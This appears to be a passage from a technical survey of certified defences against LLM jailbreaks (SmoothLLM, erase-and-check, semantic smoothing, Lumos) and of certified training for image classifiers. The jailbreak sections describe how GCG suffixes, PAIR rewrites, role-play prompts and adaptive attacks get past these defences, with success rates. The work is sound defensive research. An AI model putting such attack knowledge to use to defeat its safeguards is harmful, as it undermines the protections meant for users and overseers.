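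SmoothLLM works well against the attacks it was built for. With more than six copies and swapped characters, it cut GCG's success rate to below 1%, from 98% on Vicuna, an open chatbot, and from 51% on Llama 2. Even two copies cut the rate to 13.9% on Vicuna. SmoothLLM is less effective against PAIR, in which a second language model rewrites the request in fluent prose. It only halved PAIR's success rate on Vicuna and GPT-4, although it cut the rate by a factor of 29 on GPT-3.5.

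Robey and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack. SmoothLLM has no usable gradient, so they built a differentiable stand-in that smooths over tokens, ran GCG on it and transferred the resulting attacks to SmoothLLM. These were no stronger than ordinary attacks. The test is useful but limited, because a poor stand-in would also produce weak attacks. It also used only gibberish additions, even though PAIR had already provided a better way to attack.

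SmoothLLM multiplies the compute needed for every answer by N, and the altered characters make answers worse. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, 20 copies at q = 5% lowered Llama 2's accuracy from 76.7% to 70.3%. Robey and colleagues propose a variant that returns the answer to the unaltered prompt unless every copy is a jailbreak, and they report that it preserves both quality and robustness. It is hard to see how it could be robust, though, because as described it would answer the original prompt, with the attack intact, exactly when the altered copies had defeated the attack.

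### A decay curve fitted to observed attacks

Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested the k-instability assumption on GCG and PAIR, using Llama 2 and Vicuna models with seven billion parameters. The attacks' success rate never dropped abruptly to zero as more characters changed. It decayed along a curve of the form

success rate = a · e^(−bk) + c

They therefore relax the assumption. An attack is (k, ε)-unstable if it succeeds with probability at most ε once at least k characters of the added text have changed. Here ε is a probability, not a limit on pixel changes. The probability that one copy defeats the attack is then at least (1 − ε) times the probability that the alteration changes at least k of those characters. The voting formula stays the same.

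Their worked example targets a 95% success rate against GCG on Llama 2. The fitted curve for swapped characters is 0.292 · e^(−0.376k) + 0.013, which falls below ε = 0.05 at k = 6. For a 240-character prompt with 100 characters of added text and q = 10%, one copy then defeats the attack with probability at least 0.93. They suggest ten copies, but by their formula two would be enough, since at least one of two succeeds 99.5% of the time.

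The formula overstates what voting can do if attacks differ in strength. Suppose 5% of attacks survive any alteration and the other 95% survive none. The measured success rate is 5%, the same as if every attack had a 5% chance on each copy. The vote defeats only 95% of these attacks however many copies it uses, but the formula gives over 99.99% for ten copies. The fitted curve levels off at 1.3% instead of zero, which is consistent with a few attacks being very robust.

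Kumarappan and Mehrotra's guarantee is a theorem whose premise is a forecast about attacks. Erase-and-check and the original image-smoothing certificate also rely on measurements, but in those methods the defender measures a filter on clean prompts, or takes votes under noise the defender draws, and a proof extends the result to every attack in the perturbation set. Kumarappan and Mehrotra measure the attacks themselves, and no proof extends those measurements to new attacks. They say that users must refit the curve for each model, attack and way of altering characters. PAIR's curve, for example, generally falls more slowly than GCG's and levels off higher. They also assume that the attacker does not adapt to the altered copies, which excludes the attackers most likely to break the premise.

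### Fluent jailbreaks

Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, tested such premises against jailbreaks written in ordinary language, where the attack is spread across the whole prompt. They gathered 100 single-message prompts, mostly from public sources, and ran them on six open-weight models. None targeted a particular defence. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

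| Model | No defence | SmoothLLM | Erase-and-check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 4.1 | 56 | 49 | 43 |
| Phi-4 | 24 | 38 | 20 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0 | 4 | 11 |
| Gemma 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| OLMo 3.1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Qwen 3.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean | 13.33 | 15.17 | 13.16 |

Neither defence made much difference on average. Swapping a tenth of the characters leaves a role-play scenario readable, so it rarely defeats the attack.

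Pratap and colleagues attribute the 14-point rise on Phi-4 to SmoothLLM, suggesting that the character noise weakens the model's tendency to refuse. The evidence for this is weak. A filter can only block prompts, so erase-and-check can't have caused the rise from 0 to 11% on DeepSeek-R1. That rise must come from randomness in the answers, the judge or the set-up, and it is nearly as large as the one on Phi-4. The Phi-4 result has a p-value of about 0.03, but it is the largest increase among 30 comparisons between a defended and an undefended model, and Pratap and colleagues did not correct for multiple comparisons.

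Their results for erase-and-check are consistent with its theorem. When the attacker has written the whole prompt and appended nothing, the theorem guarantees only that the procedure flags the prompt at least as often as the filter alone would. The certified 92% was measured on short, blunt requests. The prompts here are long role-plays of about 400 tokens, and a defender would have to measure the filter's detection rate on them separately.

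### Certified semantic smoothing

Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, smooth over whole tokens instead of characters. Their method always keeps the system's instructions and formatting, which the attacker can't change. It keeps a random m of the n tokens in the user's message and hides the rest by blocking the network's attention to them. It classifies the model's response as a refusal or an answer, repeats this for 100,000 random selections and takes the majority. Since models handle such gaps badly, they first fine-tune the model on messages with missing tokens.

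The certificate is meant to cover one message and every version of it with up to r tokens replaced. A random selection avoids all r replaced tokens with probability

ρ = C(n − r, m) / C(n, m)

When the model sees the same text as before, its vote cannot change. In the worst case, every other vote changes, so the majority class's share of the votes falls by at most 1 − ρ and the rival's share rises by at most the same amount. The majority is therefore safe if the original gap between the shares exceeds 2(1 − ρ).

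Cheng and colleagues derive this condition in their proof, but their theorem and algorithm use 1 − 2ρ, which sets the required gap too low by 1. Their recommended setting keeps 70% of the tokens, so a single replaced token appears in 70% of the selections. A model that reacts to that token could change 70% of the votes and reverse the outcome. The correct condition requires a gap above 1.4, which is impossible because the gap between two vote shares cannot exceed 1. The algorithm would issue a certificate for any gap above 0.4.

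The table compares the radii that Cheng and colleagues report with the largest radius possible under the correct condition for a long message and a unanimous vote. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Tokens kept | Reported median radius | Largest radius the proof allows | MMLU accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28 | 6 | 34.2 |
| 30% | 21 | 1 | 56.1 |
| 50% | 15 | 0 | 65.8 |
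| 70% | 8 | 0 | 67.9 |

Even the lenient rule cannot produce the figures in the last row. With 100,000 unanimous votes at the paper's confidence level, the gap is provably at least 0.99986, which would certify at most seven replaced tokens under that rule. Another table in the paper gives an average radius of 14.6 for the same setting.

The certificate covers only replaced tokens, because the proof compares two messages of equal length, position by position. GCG-style attacks usually append text, which falls outside the certified set unless the original message already has positions for it.

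The measured robustness does not depend on the faulty theorem. On Llama 3 8B, GCG's success rate fell from 84.2% to 1.2%. Cheng and colleagues tested with attacks designed for a single model run, so an attack optimised against the vote might do better. Their figures for accuracy and speed are inconsistent. Accuracy on harmless questions in the recommended setting is 94.1% in one table and 67.9% in another, and the time per query is 1.95 seconds in one and 98 milliseconds in the other. Neither time looks long enough for the 100,000 selections behind a certificate.

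### Lumos: bounds on a frequency

Lumos, a programming language by Chaudhary and colleagues, lets users certify how often a model behaves well, rather than how it behaves on every altered version of one prompt. It does not defend the model. The user writes a program that draws random prompts, runs the model on them and checks the responses. From the number of successes, Lumos computes a Clopper–Pearson confidence interval for the true success rate.

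One of their examples concerns conversations with several turns. The user supplies a graph of questions that might draw out harmful answers, with edges between questions of similar meaning. The program picks a random question, moves to a random neighbour, then to another it has not yet used, and asks the model all three questions in one conversation. A judge labels each answer, and the conversation counts as a success only if all three answers are safe.

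If 1,000 such conversations all stayed safe, the true rate of safe conversations would be at least 99.6% with 95% confidence. This takes 3,000 model calls and 3,000 judgements, whatever the model's size, and needs no access to its weights. The samples must be independent and come from the same distribution, so Chaudhary and colleagues require any outside tool, such as the judge, to keep no memory between runs and behave the same way throughout.

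Their results also include limits on bad behaviour. In simulated driving scenes with right turns in the rain, Qwen-VL, a model that reads images and text, gave safe responses at most 10% of the time. For privacy, they combined the sampling with Beaver, a verifier that bounds the probability of a leak over all the outputs a model might generate for one prompt. With 95% confidence, the small language model Qwen-3 (4B) had at least a 24% chance of revealing private email information on the adversarial prompts they defined.

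These bounds apply to the distribution of prompts the user chose. If that distribution includes jailbreaks, the bound covers them only in the proportions in which the program samples them. An attacker does not choose prompts at random. In the conversation example, up to 0.4% of the sampled conversations could still end in a harmful answer, and an attacker who finds one can use it every time.

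## How hybrid methods are tuned and compared

Language-model defences are hard to rank because each is tested with its own prompts, judges and attacks. The published rankings of interval-based training methods for images changed when researchers retrained the methods under equal conditions, and changed again when others tuned each method more thoroughly. This happened even though most papers since 2021 have used the same datasets, perturbation sizes and network, which should make these methods easier to compare.

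### The usual test bed

The standard comparison covers MNIST at ε = 0.1 and 0.3, CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255 and 8/255, and TinyImageNet at ε = 1/255. The images are small, at 28 × 28, 32 × 32 and 64 × 64 pixels respectively. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, and TinyImageNet has 100,000 in 200 classes. The network is CNN-7, which has five convolutional layers and two fully connected ones. On CIFAR-10, nearly all of its 17 million weights are in the layer that connects 32,768 convolutional outputs to 512 neurons.

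CNN-7 is a weak classifier by current standards, even without any defence. *CTBENCH* reports that with ordinary training it classifies 91.27% of CIFAR-10 and 47.96% of TinyImageNet correctly. The best ordinary models that Bunzel lists reach 99.5% on CIFAR-10 and 91.0% on full-size ImageNet.

Verification time is the main reason to keep networks small. At ε = 2/255 on CIFAR-10, *CTBENCH* reports about 10 hours on one GPU to train a network with MTL-IBP and 75 hours to certify it.

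### Retraining every method under equal conditions

Before *CTBENCH*, papers usually copied the scores of competing methods from the original publications, which had used different verifiers and time limits. The copied score was also the best of three training runs. For MTL-IBP at 2/255, certified accuracy has a standard deviation of 0.37 points between runs, so picking the best of three adds about 0.3 points on average.

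*CTBENCH*, by Mao, Balauca and Vechev, implements the methods in one code library. It trains CNN-7 with a common schedule and one fixed random seed, tunes each method by grid search, and gives the same verifier 1,000 seconds per image. It also corrects the use of batch normalisation, which relies on averages over a batch of images. Older code used one set of averages for the attack and another for the clean loss, so the two were computed on slightly different networks. The fix makes it possible to give the clean loss some weight during training, which raised both standard and certified accuracy at small ε.

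Each cell below gives the published figure, then the retrained one, in percent.

| Setting | Accuracy | IBP | SABR | TAPS | MTL-IBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | Standard | 98.84 → 98.87 | 99.23 → 99.08 | 99.19 → 99.16 | 99.25 → 99.18 |
| MNIST, 0.1 | Certified | 97.95 → 98.26 | 98.22 → 98.40 | 98.39 → 98.52 | 98.38 → 98.37 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | Standard | 97.67 → 98.54 | 98.75 → 98.66 | 97.94 → 98.56 | 98.80 → 98.74 |
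| MNIST, 0.3 | Certified | 93.10 → 93.80 | 93.40 → 93.68 | 93.62 → 93.95 | 93.62 → 93.90 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 66.84 → 67.49 | 79.24 → 77.86 | 75.09 → 74.44 | 80.11 → 78.82 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Certified | 52.85 → 55.99 | 62.84 → 63.61 | 61.56 → 61.27 | 63.24 → 64.41 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 48.94 → 48.51 | 52.38 → 52.71 | 49.76 → 49.96 | 53.35 → 54.28 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Certified | 34.97 → 35.28 | 35.13 → 35.34 | 35.10 → 35.25 | 35.44 → 35.41 |
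| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 25.92 → 26.77 | 28.85 → 30.58 | 28.34 → 28.64 | 37.56 → 35.97 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Certified | 17.87 → 19.82 | 20.46 → 20.96 | 20.82 → 21.58 | 26.09 → 27.73 |

Certified accuracy rose in 17 of the 20 cases. Plain IBP, the oldest method, gained the most in all five settings, which narrowed the newer methods' lead over it. On MNIST at 0.3, TAPS's lead over IBP fell from 0.52 points to 0.15. On CIFAR-10, MTL-IBP's lead fell from 10.4 points to 8.4 at 2/255 and from 0.47 to 0.13 at 8/255.

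One case shows how much tuning contributed. IBP's published certified accuracy on MNIST at 0.3 is 93.10%. The same settings gave 93.18% in the new code, and tuning raised this to 93.80%. The team warns that the gains can't generally be separated this way, because the repaired code allows settings that the old code did not.

Over three seeds at 8/255, the four methods average between 34.89% and 35.23% certified accuracy, with standard deviations from 0.18 to 0.62, so certified accuracy doesn't separate them. Standard accuracy does separate them, with MTL-IBP averaging 53.72% and IBP 48.74%. At 2/255, MTL-IBP averages 64.00% certified accuracy and IBP 55.32%, a gap far larger than the variation between seeds.

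The methods also succeed on largely the same images. Of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images at 2/255, the verifier certified 4,311 for all six certified training methods compared and 2,350 for none. If the methods failed independently, those numbers would be about 507 and 35. A new method can therefore gain mostly on the remaining third of the images, which were certified for some methods but not others. The choice among strong verifiers matters much less. On one network at 2/255, the verifiers MN-BaB and OVAL disagreed about only 15 of the 10,000 images.

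In the table, SABR gained 0.77 points of certified accuracy at 2/255 and lost 1.38 points of standard accuracy. The team tuned for certified accuracy, so SABR may have only moved to a different point on the same trade-off between the two. Comparing one network per method can't show whether the method itself improved.

### Comparing whole trade-offs

Kaulen and colleagues compare many networks for each method. One network dominates another if it is at least as good on both standard and certified accuracy and better on one of them. The networks that no other network dominates form the Pareto front, where higher standard accuracy comes with lower certified accuracy.

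At a perturbation radius of 2/255, one MTL-IBP network has 81.54% standard and 62.82% certified accuracy. A SABR network with 81.96% standard and 64.11% certified accuracy dominates it. Another SABR network (79.90% standard, 64.49% certified) and another MTL-IBP network (79.87% standard, 64.54% certified) are both on the Pareto front, although the differences between them are far too small to matter.

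The search for each method and setting works as follows:

1. Allow wide ranges for 12 to 14 training settings, including the learning rate, the length of the ramp-up, the training radius and the method's own coefficient.
2. Train ten networks with random settings. After that, fit a statistical model to the results so far, and let it propose the settings expected to push the front outwards the most.
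3. Measure each network's standard accuracy, and estimate its certified accuracy with IBP, then CROWN-IBP, then CROWN, running the slower bounds only on images that the faster ones left undecided.
4. Stop after 100 networks. Do this three times with different random seeds and merge the three fronts.
5. Drop near-duplicates, then run α,β-CROWN on the rest, with up to 1,000 seconds per image.

The search also avoids extreme trade-offs. At 2/255, for instance, it looks for networks with at least 60% standard and 40% certified accuracy.

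For each method, the table shows the two ends of its front on CIFAR-10 and one network from the middle. Each cell gives standard accuracy, then certified accuracy, in percent.

| Setting | Method | Highest standard accuracy | Middle | Highest certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | SABR | 83.10 / 60.03 | 81.96 / 64.11 | 79.90 / 64.49 |
| 2/255 | MTL-IBP | 81.54 / 62.82 | 79.87 / 64.54 | 79.10 / 64.61 |
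| 2/255 | CROWN-IBP | 79.49 / 54.13 | 77.69 / 57.11 | 76.33 / 60.94 |
| 2/255 | IBP | 75.26 / 54.29 | 71.40 / 55.54 | 69.18 / 55.99 |
| 8/255 | SABR | 59.12 / 28.68 | 58.12 / 31.55 | 54.93 / 34.96 |
| 8/255 | MTL-IBP | 58.82 / 32.55 | 55.03 / 34.72 | 51.87 / 35.74 |
| 8/255 | CROWN-IBP | 61.43 / 28.72 | 55.11 / 33.77 | 49.73 / 34.78 |
| 8/255 | IBP | 62.20 / 28.33 | 56.87 / 32.83 | 50.98 / 35.35 |

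At 2/255, SABR is better for standard accuracy, while MTL-IBP has the highest certified accuracy, only 0.12 points above SABR. This trade-off is much clearer on TinyImageNet, where one SABR network reaches 42.10% standard and 27.42% certified accuracy and one MTL-IBP network reaches 39.75% and 30.67%.

At 8/255, every method contributes to the combined front, and IBP and CROWN-IBP have the highest standard accuracies. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that certified training has improved only marginally at larger radii since IBP. They attribute part of the older methods' improvement to restoring the weight on the clean loss, which Gowal and colleagues used in 2018 but later work dropped. This was important for both IBP and CROWN-IBP. At 2/255, CROWN-IBP's standard accuracy rose from 67.60% in *CTBENCH* to 76.33%, and its certified accuracy from 57.11% to 60.94%.

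On TinyImageNet, tuning changed the scores more than a new method usually does. It raised SABR's standard accuracy by about 10 points over its *CTBENCH* score, to 40.61%, and its certified accuracy by about 8 points, to 28.86%. Retuned MTL-IBP reached 30.67% certified accuracy, above the 27.88% and 28.19% published for CC-Dist and AD-CERT, which are distillation methods that learn from a teacher. However, CC-Dist has 4 points more standard accuracy than MTL-IBP. Nobody has tuned the distillation methods this thoroughly, so the two approaches can't yet be ranked fairly.

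The search uses fast bounds to choose which networks to verify fully, but these bounds sometimes rank networks differently from α,β-CROWN. Among the networks on the final front, the rank correlation between the two measures is 0.98 for MTL-IBP at 8/255 but only 0.33 at 2/255, so the search may have discarded networks that α,β-CROWN would have ranked higher.

The allowed ranges also excluded some good settings. Kaulen and colleagues capped SABR's box ratio at 0.5, but *CTBENCH* had found 0.7 to be best at 8/255. The SABR network with the highest certified accuracy at that radius used the maximum ratio, so a wider range might have helped it. MTL-IBP's α also reached the limits of its range, 0.001 at 2/255 and 0.5 at 8/255.

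### Tuning on the test images

All the figures above share a more serious problem. Researchers usually choose settings by their accuracy on the test images, then report accuracy on those same images. Some settings do well partly because they happen to suit those 10,000 images or that random seed, and this luck inflates the published score.

Kaulen and colleagues followed the custom of tuning on test images so that their results would be comparable, then measured its effect on CIFAR-10. They set aside a random 20% of the training images, repeated the whole search, tuning on those images, and measured the resulting networks on the test set. The fronts tuned on test images strictly dominated the new ones for every method at 2/255, and almost always did at 8/255. They conclude that earlier evaluations substantially overestimated performance on new images. Setting aside training images may also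 have lowered the networks' accuracy, in which case the overestimate is smaller than the gap between the fronts.

They also retrained each network on the front with three seeds. After retraining, some configurations dominated others, so a few had reached the front by luck. The largest standard deviation was 0.5 points, and they treat smaller differences from earlier results as ties. By that standard, MTL-IBP's 0.12-point lead over SABR at 2/255 counts as a tie, as do most of the certified-accuracy records on MNIST and on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Hybrid training's advantage over plain IBP at small ε is many times larger than 0.5 points.

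### Verification time and the case for cheap bounds

On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, verification took far longer than the search. For MTL-IBP, the search took 237 hours and verifying the ten resulting networks took 1,311 hours, mostly spent on a few images that reached the time limit. At 8/255, the MTL-IBP search took 340 hours and verification took 391. On TinyImageNet, the search took longer than verification, at 1,577 hours against 208.

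Kaulen and colleagues cut the verifier's time limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image, which reduced the total time from 1,311 to 208 hours for MTL-IBP and from 1,585 to 227 hours for SABR. They describe the saving as more than tenfold, but these totals give a factor of six to seven. Nearly the same networks stayed on the fronts, though certified accuracy was slightly lower because the verifier settled fewer images. On TinyImageNet, a limit of 250 seconds was enough and roughly halved the time.

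A long time limit therefore raises the reported scores a little but hardly affects which method looks better. Kaulen and colleagues argue that the field should design training methods for networks that can be verified with little compute, instead of using ever longer limits to certify more images. Their main reason is that few research groups have access to thousands of GPU-hours per comparison. Fast proofs would also suit deployed systems, which can't spend minutes on every input.

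How much certified accuracy this would lose depends on what counts as cheap. Branch and bound with a 100-second limit loses little, but dropping it altogether loses a lot at small ε, as these *CTBENCH* results for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 show.

| Training method | Standard (%) | Certified by IBP (%) | Certified by IBP and CROWN-IBP (%) | Certified with branch and bound (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 67.49 | 54.22 | 54.57 | 55.99 |
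| TAPS | 74.44 | 28.22 | 50.14 | 61.27 |
| SABR | 77.86 | 12.12 | 44.79 | 63.61 |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82 | 0.62 | 23.31 | 64.41 |

The ranking reverses exactly under the low-compute bounds. Someone limited to them would pick the IBP network and lose 11 points of standard accuracy and 10 points of certified accuracy compared with using MTL-IBP and branch and bound.

That comparison understates what fast verification can do, because the team tuned these networks for the stronger verifier. Full CROWN bounds, which take longer than CROWN-IBP but need no branching, do much better on an MTL-IBP network trained with a larger share of interval loss. When Kaulen and colleagues retrained the MTL-IBP settings published in 2024, CROWN certified 50.09% of images at 80.04% standard accuracy. An IBP network in the same test reached 53.21% certified accuracy and 67.35% standard accuracy. Compared with the best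 branch-and-bound results, the MTL-IBP network verified with CROWN loses about 14 points of certified accuracy and almost no standard accuracy.

At 8/255, using CROWN alone instead of branch and bound loses much less certified accuracy. The published MTL-IBP network has 34.64% with CROWN alone and 35.44% with branch and bound. Kaulen and colleagues want research to concentrate on large radii, and a method built for fast proofs would lose very little certified accuracy there.

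### The gap to the best empirical defences

RobustBench has no CIFAR-10 ranking at 2/255, so the comparison with empirical defences has to use 8/255. The most robust network in Bunzel's July 2026 survey uses *MeanSparse*, which is applied after adversarial training. It computes each feature channel's average over the training set and replaces values close to that average with the average. This removes small variations that an attacker could exploit, and it raised the AutoAttack accuracy record from 73.71% to 75.28%.

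The best certified accuracy for a ReLU network at this radius is 39 points lower, at 35.84%, from Melis and colleagues' AD-CERT. An adversarially trained CNN-7 can be used to split the gap into parts. The one below was trained with EDAC, a refinement of PGD training that *CTBENCH* includes as a baseline.

| Network, CIFAR-10 at 8/255 | Standard (%) | AutoAttack (%) | Certified (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
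| Best on RobustBench | 93.6 | 75.28 | no figure |
| CNN-7, adversarial training (EDAC) | 78.95 | 42.48 | about 0 |
| CNN-7, AD-CERT | 53.69 | 36.69 | 35.84 |

About 33 points of the 39-point gap are between the two adversarially trained networks, and come from differences in architecture, data, scale and training recipe rather than from certification. Training the same small network for certification lowers its accuracy under AutoAttack by 6 points, and the verifier leaves another 0.85 points unresolved.

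The 40-point gap in standard accuracy splits the other way, with about 15 points coming from the larger network and its training and 25 from making CNN-7 certifiable. Most of the accuracy that certified training loses at this radius is therefore on ordinary images.

The choice of baseline matters for this split. *CTBENCH* also reports a case where certified training is more robust than PGD training: its SABR network has 36.11% accuracy under attack, while its PGD-trained CNN-7 has 35.93% AutoAttack accuracy. But De Palma's PGD-trained CNN-7 reached 41.62%, so the *CTBENCH* baseline was probably undertrained or overfitted.

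Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured what scale contributes. They trained networks of 6 to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million generated CIFAR-10 images of varying quality, and fitted the loss under attack with

loss = A / N^a + B / D^b + E

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are fitted constants. B and E fall as the generated images become more realistic. The fit showed that earlier record holders had divided their compute badly between network size and data. Using the better division, a network three times smaller beat the previous record by one point for the same training compute.

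Their largest run used 300 million generated images and more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations, and reached 74% accuracy under AutoAttack. By a rough count, training CNN-7 with MTL-IBP takes fewer than 10¹⁷ operations, at least ten thousand times fewer.

This recipe does not transfer directly to hybrid training. Generated images made hybrid training perform much worse in Altstidl and colleagues' experiments, and networks deeper than seven layers became less accurate even on their training data. Wider networks help. When Kaulen and colleagues repeated their search on five architectures at 2/255, a CNN-7 with twice as many filters gave very strong trade-offs. However, the standard CNN-7 still supplied more than half of SABR's front, and one five-layer network appeared on MTL-IBP's. The search used a 300-second limit, which may have favoured the smaller networks.

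The gain from data has been larger for SortNet, whose architecture limits its Lipschitz constant. With generated images it reaches 41.78% certified accuracy at 8/255, within a point of the adversarially trained CNN-7's accuracy under attack. On ImageNet the gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack remains wide. *MeanSparse* holds the record there too, with 62.12% AutoAttack accuracy at 4/255 on full-size images. The best interval-trained networks reach about 14% certified accuracy on 64 × 64 images, at the smaller ε of 1/255.

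The target for robust accuracy is below 100%. Bartoldson and colleagues predict that adversarial training on CIFAR-10 will level off near 90%, and estimate that matching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations. In a small test, people agreed with the original label on only about 90% of the images that AutoAttack produced against their best network. The attack had changed the rest enough to look like something else. People no longer recognised one horse, for example, but a classifier certified at 8/255 on the original image would still have to label the altered one a horse.
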